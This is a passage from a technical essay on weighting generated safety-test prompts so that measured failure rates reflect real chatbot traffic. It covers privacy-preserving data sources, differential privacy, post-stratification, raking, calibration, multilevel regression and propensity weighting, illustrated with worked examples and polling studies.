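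Those percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect harmful turns to disappear more often. Someone who asks for something illegal or embarrassing has more reason to use a temporary chat or delete the conversation. Signals also excludes users OpenAI has banned. Companies ban people partly for harmful requests, so this removes some of the cases a safety team would want to count. If a few users send most of the harmful messages, banning them could remove most of those messages from the data.

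Other exclusions could push the estimate up. A lawyer may opt out to protect clients, and most business traffic is probably harmless, so leaving it out would make harmful requests look more common. The overall bias could go in either direction, and it may differ between types of harm. For example, people in distress might delete their chats while people writing violent fiction keep theirs.

### Automated classification

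Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to study conversations without having staff read them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a layer of AI assistants that observes patterns in users' data indirectly. A model first summarises features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model instructed to omit private details writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the descriptions for anything that might identify someone. Staff see the remaining groups and their sizes.

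Because Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, it can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to list. But its minimum group size hides new misuse until enough people have tried it.

OpenAI uses fixed labels for Signals. The February 2026 version of its *Download data and methodology* describes a random sample of 100,000 conversations for each month from July 2024 to December 2025. A language model removed identifying information, and OpenAI separated each message from its account. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned the labels, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Every message had an equal chance of being sampled, so long conversations counted for more than in OpenAI's earlier study, which took one message from each sampled conversation. The source table was itself a sample, taken at a rate that changed over time, so OpenAI adjusted the weights to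 keep the months comparable.

Because the researchers could not read ChatGPT messages, they checked the classifiers' labels against human judgements of WildChat conversations, which users had agreed to make public. This protects ChatGPT's users, but it measures the classifiers' errors on a different population.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 for free and individual paid plans. It breaks usage down by topic, type of request, work use, region, age and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine, but not by harm. Even if it did, each monthly sample of 100,000 messages would contain only about five examples of a harm that occurs in 5 per 100,000 messages. It also leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A developer correcting safety data for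 a coding agent would need another source.

To protect privacy, OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups. An earlier OpenAI study used a clean room, a restricted system that lets researchers run analyses without exporting individual records. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the study released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

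A minimum group size does not protect privacy on its own. Suppose a company published the number of health messages sent by all 101 employees of a firm, and the number sent by the 100 employees other than the director. Both groups are large enough, but subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of health messages the director sent.

### Differential privacy

Random noise can prevent this kind of subtraction, and differential privacy is a precise way to state how much protection the noise gives. Let D be a set of users' conversations and D′ the same set without one of the users. A procedure M for producing a published result is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

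Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε (epsilon) is 1, including one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

A company can publish a count this way by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The noise has a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one user can change the count, and a standard deviation of √2 times the scale. If a user can add at most 10 turns to the count and ε is 1, the scale is 10, the standard deviation is about 14, and the noise is between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

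The noise stays the same size however many turns the company counts. The table shows the effect of this noise when a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, ignoring ordinary sampling error.

| Turns counted | Harmful turns | Standard deviation of noise | 95% range of the published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 14 | −25 to 35 |
| 1 million | 50 | 14 | 20 to 80 |
| 10 million | 500 | 14 | 470 to 530 |

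With a million turns, the noise is about 28% of the true count, so the company can still tell that the harm exists and roughly how common it is. With 100,000 turns, the published count would be negative about 30% of the time.

The limit of 10 turns per user leads to an undercount when some users send far more harmful messages than that. If 20 users sent 50 each, the company would count only 200 of the 1,000. Raising the limit to 50 would include them all, but the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 71. The higher limit is clearly better for this harm, but if 50 people each mentioned a harm once, the standard deviation would be larger than the count itself. The company also has to choose the limit without looking at the private data, or use some of its privacy allowance to look.

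Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If the company publishes the count every month at ε = 1, a regular user is guaranteed only ε = 12 over the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to use ε = 1/12 each month, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 170.

A joint table counts combinations of features, such as topic by language by length. It needs no more noise per cell than a single total, provided that each turn falls in one cell and the limit of 10 turns applies to the whole table. But the counts are much smaller. With 28 topics, 10 languages and 4 length bands, the table has 1,120 cells, so 50 harmful turns would average less than one per 20 cells. A developer could learn the joint distribution of ordinary traffic from such a table, but almost nothing about how a rare harm varies with topic, language and length.

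OpenAI adds differentially private noise to Signals, but its February 2026 methodology describes the noise only in words and gives no value for ε. For version 3.0, *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to a separate data dictionary. Without ε and the limit on each user's contribution, a developer can't work out how much of a small difference between two published shares is noise.

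### Computation on devices and private text

A company can also leave the text on users' devices and collect only answers about it. Suppose a million phones each report whether their user made a certain harmful request this week. Each phone could satisfy differential privacy at ε = 1, without users having to trust the company, by sending the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The company knows this error rate, so it can correct for it with the same formula as for an imperfect detector.

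The corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 960 users. If 1,500 users (0.15%) had made the request, the count would barely stand out from the noise, and a harm involving 50 users would be undetectable. If a trusted company saw the exact count and added the noise itself, it would need a standard deviation of only 1.4. Encryption that reveals only the sum across phones can recover much of this accuracy.

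On-device computation would add less protection for ChatGPT and Claude, because they run mainly on company servers that receive the text anyway. It is better suited to text people type on their phones, and Google has used such typing data to reweight synthetic training text.

Differentially private text is closer to what safety training needs. A developer trains a generative model on real conversations, limiting each user's effect on every training step and adding noise. The developer can then generate any number of prompts without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it already covers the model. But the noise obscures whatever only a few people write, so the model is least likely to learn the rarest dangerous requests. The generated prompts are also still synthetic, and may have some of the unnatural tidiness that the correction was supposed to remove.

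### Who agrees to share

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users about the privacy of their conversations. 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than email or social media posts. Even so, 47.0% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35.3% said they discussed their finances.

The survey also tested what would make sharing acceptable. Each participant rated 30 short descriptions of someone obtaining their ChatGPT conversations, in which the researchers varied seven features at random. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The researchers detected no effect from the type of recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, or from whether the purpose was research or advertising. Developers therefore have little reason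 to expect that many more people will share their chats if the request mentions safety, although the result doesn't prove that purpose is irrelevant.

People who do share their data may therefore be unusual. Tran and colleagues found that users would not trade access to their email, search history or devices for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people $5 each for their complete ChatGPT histories. The two offers involved different data, but the contrast suggests that donors care less about privacy than most users, or that people are less protective in practice than in surveys.

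### InVivoGPT

Karnam and colleagues recruited donors for their collection, InVivoGPT, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They asked the donors to request their data under the GDPR's right of access. Donors had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The collection contains 825,672 turns in 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

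Donors handed over histories written before they knew of the study, so being observed could not have affected what they wrote, as it could have on WildChat. They also couldn't select only flattering conversations, except by deleting the others beforehand. Even among 300 heavy WildChat users who met the same activity requirements, conversations averaged 2.6 turns, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT. A reference sample from WildChat would therefore contain too few long conversations, where harm can build up gradually.

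But the donors don't represent ChatGPT's users. Of the donors, 61% were male, 43.7% were aged 25 to 34, and only four were 65 or older. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The paper reports no weighting, and its stated aim was to find trends, not exact population estimates. Weighting by age and sex would not restore light users, whom the entry requirements excluded, or chats that donors had deleted over the previous three years.

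The large number of turns also gives a misleading impression of precision, because turns from one person resemble each other. If each person contributes m turns and the correlation between two turns from the same person is ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

total turns/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

InVivoGPT has about 2,750 turns per person. If turns from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, a value used only for illustration, the dataset's 825,672 turns would give as much precision as about 6,000 independent ones. The number of people matters even more for rare misuse. If one user in 1,000 asked for help with a certain crime, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 300 donors had done so, even if such users donated as readily as everyone else.

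Other developers can't use the conversations as a reference sample because the researchers promised not to share them with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end.

### The Rutgers panel

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a far larger group. Between July 2025 and June 2026, 73,852 volunteers in the United States gave researchers their ChatGPT conversations, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. That is about one conversation a week per person, compared with four or five a week in InVivoGPT, so the panel probably includes many more occasional users. If one adult in 1,000 made a certain harmful request, the data would include about 66 of them.

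The project's front page describes the panel as opt-in but doesn't give the recruitment method or any weights. Anyone using the figures as a reference needs both. People who use ChatGPT for something illegal have a reason not to join, and employees may be unable to share conversations from work accounts. The figures also exclude minors and everyone outside the United States.

The two collections sometimes give similar figures for ordinary topics. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers panel and 10.1% in InVivoGPT. But the Rutgers figure rises to 22% when a classifier counts any conversation about health, including emotional support. A developer has to use the same definition for generated and real prompts, or the weights will partly correct for a difference in labelling. The similarity is also weak evidence about harmful requests, since people who make them may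 avoid both studies.

Rutgers publishes only aggregate data, with a dashboard for comparing groups of people. It could therefore supply topic totals for adults in the United States, but not the prompts developers would need to compare wording.

### Buying or downloading prompts

Developers can buy conversations that users have agreed to share. MFour's *ChatGPT Conversation Data* offers complete threads from paid panelists, along with their age, gender and income. The company replaces names, places and other identifying details with placeholders. A classifier trained to distinguish these prompts from generated ones might learn to spot the placeholders, which would ruin any weights based on its output. Developers could prevent this by using the same placeholders in the generated prompts.

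Anyone can download the public collections, but they have the selection problems described earlier. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses both WildChat and ShareChat, warns against treating differences between such collections as nationally representative rates. Publishing conversations can also expose personal information, and removing them later can't undo that. Tran and colleagues note that ShareGPT, an earlier collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal information.

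### What each source can supply

| Route | Topic totals | Joint tables | Individual prompts | Available to | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own permitted logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, after removing identifiers | The company | The company stores and reuses the text, and some identifying details may remain |
| Clio | Yes, for groups it finds | For large groups | No | Anthropic, and the public where it releases results | Models process the conversations, and summaries could leak details |
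| Signals | Yes | A few, such as topic by age | No | Anyone | Models process sampled messages, and each release reveals a little |
| Differentially private counts | Yes | If the cells are large | No | Anyone, once published | Measured by ε, which adds up over releases |
| Computation on devices | Yes, for common behaviour | Only coarse ones | No | The company | Text stays on the device, but each report reveals a little |
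| Differentially private text | Approximate | Approximate | Synthetic ones only | Anyone the developer allows | Measured by ε, and the developer must train on real text |
| Rutgers panel | Yes | Some, through the dashboard | No | Anyone | Researchers hold a year of each member's conversations |
| InVivoGPT | Yes | Those the researchers publish | Research team only | Anyone for published results | Researchers hold complete histories until they delete them |
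| MFour | Yes | Yes | Yes, with placeholders | Paying customers | Buyers receive whole conversations linked to demographics |
| WildChat and ShareChat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers and developers | Published text can identify people and is hard to recall |

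## Weighting generated data to known traffic totals

Most of these sources give outsiders only totals, such as the share of messages about health. Pollsters use several corrections that need only such totals when they have census figures but know nothing else about the people who didn't answer. A developer can sort generated prompts into the groups the totals describe, then weight each prompt so that each group counts in proportion to its share of real traffic.

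### Post-stratification

Let P_g be the share of traffic that falls in group g, and Q_g the share of the generated data that does. Post-stratification gives every generated prompt in the group the weight

w_g = P_g/Q_g.

If health questions are 10% of traffic and 2% of the generated prompts, each generated health question counts five times.

This weight is the density ratio p(x)/q(x) under an extra assumption. The frequency of an input in traffic is its group's share times its frequency within the group, so p(x) = P_g × p(x|g), and likewise q(x) = Q_g × q(x|g). If prompts within a group have the same distribution in both places, the second factors cancel and leave P_g/Q_g. A weaker condition is enough for estimating a failure rate: within each group, the model has to fail equally often on generated and real prompts. The estimate is then

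deployment failure rate = sum over groups of P_g × (failure rate on generated prompts in group g).

The totals can't show whether that condition holds.

Researchers already use this method on language models, though rarely to match user traffic. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) tests models on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then weights the two classes to match their shares in the population. If positives were 1% of real cases, each would get a weight of 0.02 and each negative 1.98. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a model rewrote benchmark questions in the styles of different people, and some rewrites failed. The researchers sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well several models had answered them, then weighted the remaining rewrites to restore the original mix of difficulty. They knew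 the group shares exactly because their target was the benchmark itself, whereas a developer matching traffic usually has only estimates.

### Four groups of prompts

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 prompts, 2,500 in each of four groups. Ordinary prompts are everyday requests. Borderline prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. Plainly harmful prompts openly ask for something the model should decline, and adversarial prompts disguise such a request. All the numbers here are invented.

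| Group | Generated share | Traffic share | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 98% | 3.92 | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Borderline but harmless | 25% | 1.5% | 0.06 | 8% | 0.120% |
| Plainly harmful | 25% | 0.45% | 0.018 | 2% | 0.009% |
| Adversarial harmful | 25% | 0.05% | 0.002 | 20% | 0.010% |

The raw failure rate is the plain average of the four rates, about 7.5%. The weighted rate is about 0.24%, roughly a thirtieth of that. A failure in the first two groups is an over-refusal, and a failure in the last two is harmful compliance. Over-refusals make up 0.218 of the 0.237 percentage points, and each counts as much as an answer that helps someone build a weapon. Weighting the groups by severity is a separate decision.

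The total also hides large changes in the rarest group. If a new version of the model failed on 40% of adversarial prompts instead of 20%, the weighted rate would rise only from 0.237% to 0.247%. A developer should report the rate for each group next to the total.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the prompts with large weights decide most of the answer. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple approximation of the loss:

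effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 38,426, so the effective sample size is about 2,600. Nearly all of that comes from the 2,500 ordinary prompts.

Kish's formula treats outcomes as equally variable at every weight, but the model almost never fails on ordinary prompts, so their failure rate has a smaller standard error than the formula assumes. Calculating the error for each of the four groups and combining the results gives a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points for the weighted rate, which is what about 6,000 random messages from real traffic would give. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11% to 0.36%. That range is still wide for a test with 10,000 prompts because the estimate for ordinary traffic depends on two or three failures. Using 8,500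 ordinary prompts and 500 in each of the other groups would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 points but make the rates for the dangerous groups less precise.

The traffic shares matter as much as the number of prompts. If borderline prompts were really 3% of traffic, and the share of ordinary prompts were correspondingly smaller, the weighted rate would be 0.36%. Repeating the calculation with other plausible shares doesn't require testing the model again.

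*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) comes closest to this calculation with real data. For each category of harm, it multiplies the share of benchmark prompts that a model did not refuse by the category's prevalence in real use. Refusal rates on the benchmark were broadly similar across categories, so most of the difference between the adjusted figures comes from prevalence. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration, since the results depend on the accuracy of the prevalence estimates and assume that models refuse real users' requests in each category about as often as the benchmark's prompts.

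### Raking when only separate totals are known

Post-stratification on several features requires a traffic share for every combination of them. A developer may know that half of traffic is in English and that half of conversations have only one turn, but not how many English conversations have only one turn. Raking needs only the separate totals, which statisticians call margins. *Bayes-raking* (2019) traces the method to Deming and Stephan in 1940, and *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) describes it as repeated post-stratification on one attribute at a time.

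Suppose 60% of the conversations in a generated set are in English and 74% have one turn, but both shares should be 50%. The first step multiplies the weights of English conversations by 50/60 and those of the others by 50/40. This brings the English share to 50%, but 70% of the weighted conversations still have one turn. The second step corrects the one-turn share but lowers the English share to 40.5%. Each repetition of the two steps brings both shares closer to 50%.

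| Kind of conversation | Generated | After the first language step | After the first turn step | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one turn | 54% | 45% | 32.1% | 37.5% |
| English, several turns | 6% | 5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Other language, one turn | 20% | 25% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Other language, several turns | 20% | 25% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

Both margins are now correct, but the link between language and length still comes from the generator. Before raking, the odds that a conversation had only one turn were nine times as high in English as in other languages, and raking doesn't change that ratio. In real traffic, language and length might be unrelated, with 25% of conversations in each of the four combinations. If the model failed on 10% of multi-turn conversations in other languages and 1% of everything else, the true failure rate would be 3.25%, but the raked data would give about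 4.4%.

A published table of language by length would fix this, because raking can use it as an additional target. The generator's prompt templates can accidentally create strong links between variables such as language and length, for example if the developers wrote all the multi-turn scenarios in one language. Checking for such links is worthwhile before relying on separate margins.

### Calibration weighting

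Many sets of weights can reproduce the same totals, and calibration weighting chooses the set that changes the starting weights least. This is different from probability calibration, which is the agreement between a classifier's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Survey calibration for causal inference* (2023) describes the method, which Deville and Särndal developed in 1992. In a probability sample, a person's starting weight d_i comes from their known chance of selection. Generated prompts have no such chance, so a developer would normally give them all the same starting weight, as *Kpop* (2021) does for survey respondents when the selection weights are unknown.

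Let x_i list the features of prompt i, such as its topic, language and number of turns, and let T be the known totals of those features. A common version chooses the weights w_i to minimise

sum of w_i × log(w_i/d_i), subject to the sum of w_i × x_i being equal to T.

The sum being minimised measures how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. Setting its derivative equal to a multiple of each constraint gives

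w_i = d_i × exp(λ·x_i),

where the numbers λ are whatever values make the totals come out right, and a constant feature in x_i fixes the sum of the weights. If every feature is a category, such as "English" or "one turn", the exponential splits into one factor for each category that the prompt belongs to. Those are the factors that raking finds by repetition, so raking is a special case of calibration weighting. *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020), a review of methods for nonprobability samples, explains the practical benefit: when the starting weights are equal, this measure of distance keeps the final ones from becoming more uneven than the totals require.

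Another common choice is to minimise the squared changes in the weights, which gives w_i = d_i × (1 + λ·x_i). This is quick to compute and closely related to linear regression, but it can give some prompts negative weights, which would subtract their failures from the total. *Kpop* warns that allowing negative weights means extrapolating beyond the kinds of respondents in the sample. For safety data, a large negative weight usually means that the generated set lacks something traffic contains, and the developer should generate it.

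Unlike raking, calibration weighting can also match averages of numerical features, such as prompt length. But *Kpop* points out that most applications match only averages, and two very different distributions can share an average. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 2.5 turns per conversation. A generated set could match that average with equal numbers of two-turn and three-turn conversations, but about 59% of WildChat conversations had a single turn and 3.7% had more than ten. A developer worried about harm that builds up over a long conversation should therefore match the share of conversations in each of several length bands.

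Calibration uses only the features of the prompts, so a developer can compute the weights before running any model and reuse them for every later version. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) notes that survey responses are not used to choose such weights. In a safety test, choosing weights without using the model's responses also makes it harder to pick, even unintentionally, the ones that give the best-looking result.

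### Too many groups and too few prompts

Finer groups make post-stratification's main assumption more plausible, since prompts that share a topic, language and length are more alike than prompts that share only a topic. But they also leave fewer prompts in each group. Seven topics, ten languages, three length bands and the four groups from the example would make 840 cells, so a set of 10,000 prompts would average about 12 per cell. In a cell of 12, a single failure raises the measured failure rate from zero to 8%, so the rate for any one cell is too imprecise to be useful.

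Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, handles this by replacing each cell's raw average with a prediction from a statistical model. Its best-known success is an opinion poll run on Microsoft's Xbox games console. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers wrongly pointed to a landslide win for Mitt Romney.

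The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell. They then predicted support for Barack Obama in each cell by adding up separate effects:

log-odds of support = baseline + effect of state + effect of age + effect of sex + ...

One model estimated whether a person backed either main candidate, and another estimated whether that candidate was Obama. Both models also used the state's vote in the previous election.

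The model assumes that the effects for, say, the 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) come from a common bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the curve's width from the data. If a state has many respondents, the prediction stays close to their answers. If it has few, the model pulls the state's effect towards zero, so the prediction relies more on what people of the same age, sex and party answered elsewhere, which statisticians call borrowing strength. As a simplified example, suppose one of ten prompts in a cell fails, similar cells have a failure rate of 2%, and the model gives that 2% as much weight as 40 prompts. The estimate for the cell is then (10 × 10% + 40 × 2%)/50 = 3.6%, rather than the observed 10%.

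The last step is ordinary post-stratification, which weights each cell's prediction by that cell's share of the electorate. Wang and colleagues took those shares from exit polls of 101,638 voters at the 2008 election, so that they used only data a forecaster would have had in 2012. The day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Their average error across the states and Washington, D.C. was 2.5 points.

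This is impressive for such a lopsided sample, but the pollsters had advantages that a safety team would lack. They knew each person's party and previous vote, which strongly predict the next vote, and they had a large dataset that gave the size of every cell. No public source gives joint totals for harmful requests. The Xbox model also adds up separate effects for traits such as age and state, which works if the difference between young and older Texans is similar to the difference between young and older people elsewhere. A language model's failures may not follow that pattern. It might correctly refuse attacks in English and answer harmless questions in Swahili, yet comply with attacks in Swahili. An additive model with few Swahili attacks would underestimate that failure, so a developer would have to include the interaction between language and request type and generate enough prompts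 to estimate it.

MRP also needs a new regression for every outcome, and therefore for every new version of the chatbot. Calibration weights are easier to maintain when a developer tracks dozens of failure types. MRP is better suited to estimating one important rate when there are many small cells.

### Choosing what to weight on

The bias in an unweighted failure rate has an exact form. If w is the correct density ratio for each generated prompt and h the chance that the model mishandles it, then

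true rate − unweighted rate = covariance of w and h across the generated prompts.

This follows because the true rate is the average of w × h, and the average of w is 1. So a feature creates bias only if it is related both to how over- or underrepresented a prompt is and to how often the model fails. For example, British spelling might be much rarer in generated prompts than in traffic. If the model treats "colour" and "color" alike, weighting on spelling removes no bias and makes the weights more uneven.

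The obvious variables to weight on are topic, language, turn count and intent. Topic has the best public totals. Language probably matters because safety training is thinner in some languages, but its mix varies across public collections. According to Zhao and colleagues, English makes up 53% of turns in WildChat and 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Turn count also differs between collections. Intent, meaning whether the user wants something harmful and is trying to disguise it, should predict failures best, but it has the weakest totals. OpenAI's public tables label intent only as asking, doing or expressing.

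The best evidence on how much the choice matters comes from opinion polling. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that run online panels of volunteers. It compared the answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality federal surveys. It tested seven combinations of weighting methods, each with demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and region) and then with political variables added (party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity).

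Without weights, the answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Demographic weighting reduced that to about 7.6, and adding the political variables reduced it by another 1.4 points on average. The best procedure still left a bias of 6.0 points, removing only about 30% of the original error. More complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples also did little to reduce the bias. For raking with all the variables, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3.

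The political variables helped most where they were closely related to the question. For voting and other political activity, the average bias was 22.3 points without weights, about 19 with demographic weights and 10.6 with political weights added. For safety data, the equivalent would be to weight on signs of harmful intent before refining the list of topics. How far Pew's percentages carry over to prompts is unknown.

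Weighting made the answers about personal finances less representative. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer. Because graduates tend to earn more, having too many of them had partly offset the sample's low income. Giving them less weight corrected the education mismatch but made the sample even poorer.

The same could happen with generated attacks if they are both too common and too easy to refuse. Suppose half the generated prompts are attacks, the model fails on 10% of them, and it never fails on anything else. The raw failure rate is 5%. In real traffic, only 10% of prompts are attacks, but they succeed 40% of the time, so the true rate is 4%. Correcting only the share of attacks gives an estimate of 1%, which is much further from the true rate than the raw 5%.

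### Topic totals for ChatGPT

OpenAI's Signals tables are the most detailed public topic totals for a large chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviewed all 24 spreadsheets in the October 2026 release. The last column below shows the weight that prompts on each topic would need for a dataset matched to July 2024 traffic to match September 2026 traffic instead.

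| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 1.08 |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.63 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.34 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 4.40 |

Information seeking accounts for about another fifth of messages, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). A dataset with perfect topic shares in 2024 would have three times as much technical help as it should two years later. Opinion polls face a similar problem over much shorter periods. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for party affiliation and found that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Likewise, if a developer changes the generator between two tests, the resulting change in the mix of prompts can look like a change in the model.

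Developers who use a public collection in place of real traffic also need to correct for the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations and report that 61.9% of the English ones began with a request for "assisting/creative writing". Writing makes up 21.4% of messages in Signals. Matching that share would give each English writing conversation a weight of about 0.35 and each of the other English conversations a weight of about 2.06.

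That weight is rough, because the two figures measure different things. Signals counts editing, translation, summaries, personal letters and fiction as writing, and puts how-to advice and tutoring under practical guidance. The WildChat scheme has no category for practical guidance, and its writing label includes "assisting", so some requests for advice may have been counted as writing. It also labels only the first turn of an English conversation, whereas Signals labels individual messages in any language. WildChat ended in spring 2024, when writing was also a larger share of ChatGPT's traffic. With the July 2024 figure, the weight would be 0.55.

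Some of the remaining gap comes from WildChat's users, a few of whom wrote enormous amounts of fiction. The labels are also uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the OpenAI study that introduced the topic scheme, reports that the researchers' check against WildChat covered only 149 conversations. Human annotators agreed only moderately on topics, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

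A developer can avoid most of the mismatch in definitions by labelling the generated prompts with OpenAI's own instructions. According to Rijo, the file that accompanies Signals prints these instructions in full, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used the same ones in 2025. The labels will match best if the developer also uses a similar model and gives it the earlier messages as context.

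Random error in the Signals totals is a smaller concern. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October release covers a million messages a month, up from 300,000. The release also gives the strength of the privacy noise (ε = 1 for July to September 2026, and weaker protection for earlier months) and hides any cell with 100 or fewer weighted requests. Sampling error, privacy noise and hidden cells should not noticeably change the share of a broad topic, though they can matter for a narrow topic in a small country.

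### Trimming large weights

A few prompts with very large weights can dominate an estimate. Survey statisticians often cap such weights, which they call trimming, and then rescale the rest. In Pew's study, Mercer and colleagues trimmed the weights from one method before using them as the starting point for raking. Trimming makes an estimate more stable but undoes part of the correction.

Suppose only 100 of 10,000 generated conversations are long, while 20% of real ones are. Each long conversation needs a weight of 20, and each short one about 0.81. The effective sample size by Kish's formula is about 2,150. Capping the weights at 5 would raise it to about 8,060, but long conversations would then count for only 5.9% of the total weight. If the model failed on 10% of long conversations and 1% of short ones, the true failure rate would be 2.8%, while the capped estimate would average 1.5%.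 Capping would reduce the standard error from 0.6 percentage points to 0.2 but introduce a downward bias of 1.3 points.

Trimming makes more sense when the large weights are mostly noise, as can happen when a model estimates a separate weight for each prompt. When a weight is large because a known group is underrepresented, a developer can generate more examples from that group, an option pollsters usually lack. If 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations were long, every weight would be 1, and the standard error would be about 0.16 points without trimming.

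## Estimating weights from a sample of real prompts

Published totals can show how much traffic is about health and how much is in Spanish, but they rarely show how users phrase their requests or which features occur together. A small reference sample of real prompts shows both, and survey methods can use it to estimate a weight for each generated prompt.

### Estimating who answers a poll

*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) combines two samples to estimate the population average of a survey answer y. The nonprobability sample, A, records y and people's characteristics x, such as age and education. The reference sample, B, records x but not y, and includes survey weights d_i, each the inverse of a person's chance of selection.

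Let π(x) be the inclusion propensity, the chance that a person with characteristics x is in A. The method models it with logistic regression:

π(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)).

If the researchers knew x for everyone in the population, they could choose the coefficients θ that maximise the log-likelihood,

sum over A of log[π(x_i)/(1 − π(x_i))] + sum over the population of log[1 − π(x_i)].

Nobody has that information, but the reference sample can estimate the second sum, as it can any population total. Substituting the estimate gives what Chen and colleagues call a pseudo-log-likelihood:

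sum over A of log[π(x_i)/(1 − π(x_i))] + sum over B of d_i × log[1 − π(x_i)].

At its maximum,

sum over A of x_i = sum over B of d_i × π(x_i) × x_i.

In words, the model has to predict the right make-up for the volunteer sample. If 4,000 of the volunteers are graduates, the propensities must imply 4,000 graduates. Each volunteer then gets the weight 1/π(x_i), and the inverse-propensity estimate is

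(sum over A of y_i/π(x_i))/(sum over A of 1/π(x_i)).

Suppose 2,000 people answer the newspaper's bus poll, 1,600 of them daily riders. The official also draws 500 of the town's 50,000 residents at random and finds 100 daily riders. Each of the 500 stands for 100 people, so the town has about 10,000 daily riders and 40,000 other residents. The inclusion propensity is therefore 16% for riders and 1% for others, and the weights are the inverses, 6.25 and 100. If 70% of the riders in the poll and 40% of the others oppose higher fares, opposition is 64% before weighting and 46% after.

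As a shortcut, earlier researchers often pooled the two samples, estimated the probability that each person came from A, and used its inverse as the weight. In the bus poll, the pooled probabilities are 94% for riders (1,600 of 1,700) and 50% for the others (400 of 800). The weights are then 1.06 and 2, and the estimate is 60%, still far too high. Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which the raw average was 28% too high. The shortcut left a bias of 14% to 17%, while their method reduced it to about 0.2%.

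The method assumes that, among people with the same x, joining the sample is unrelated to the answer y. It also assumes that everyone has some chance of joining and that one person's joining doesn't affect another's. The first assumption can't be tested with the two samples, because B has no answers.

### Volunteers in an online poll

Chen and colleagues applied their method to 9,301 interviews that the Pew Research Center bought from eight online survey companies in 2015. Graduates made up 42% of the respondents but 31% of adults in the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey with a supplement on volunteering. The researchers used that survey's 80,075 respondents as one reference sample and the 441,456 respondents to a government health survey as another. The table shows estimates based on the first reference sample and a method that combines weighting with prediction.

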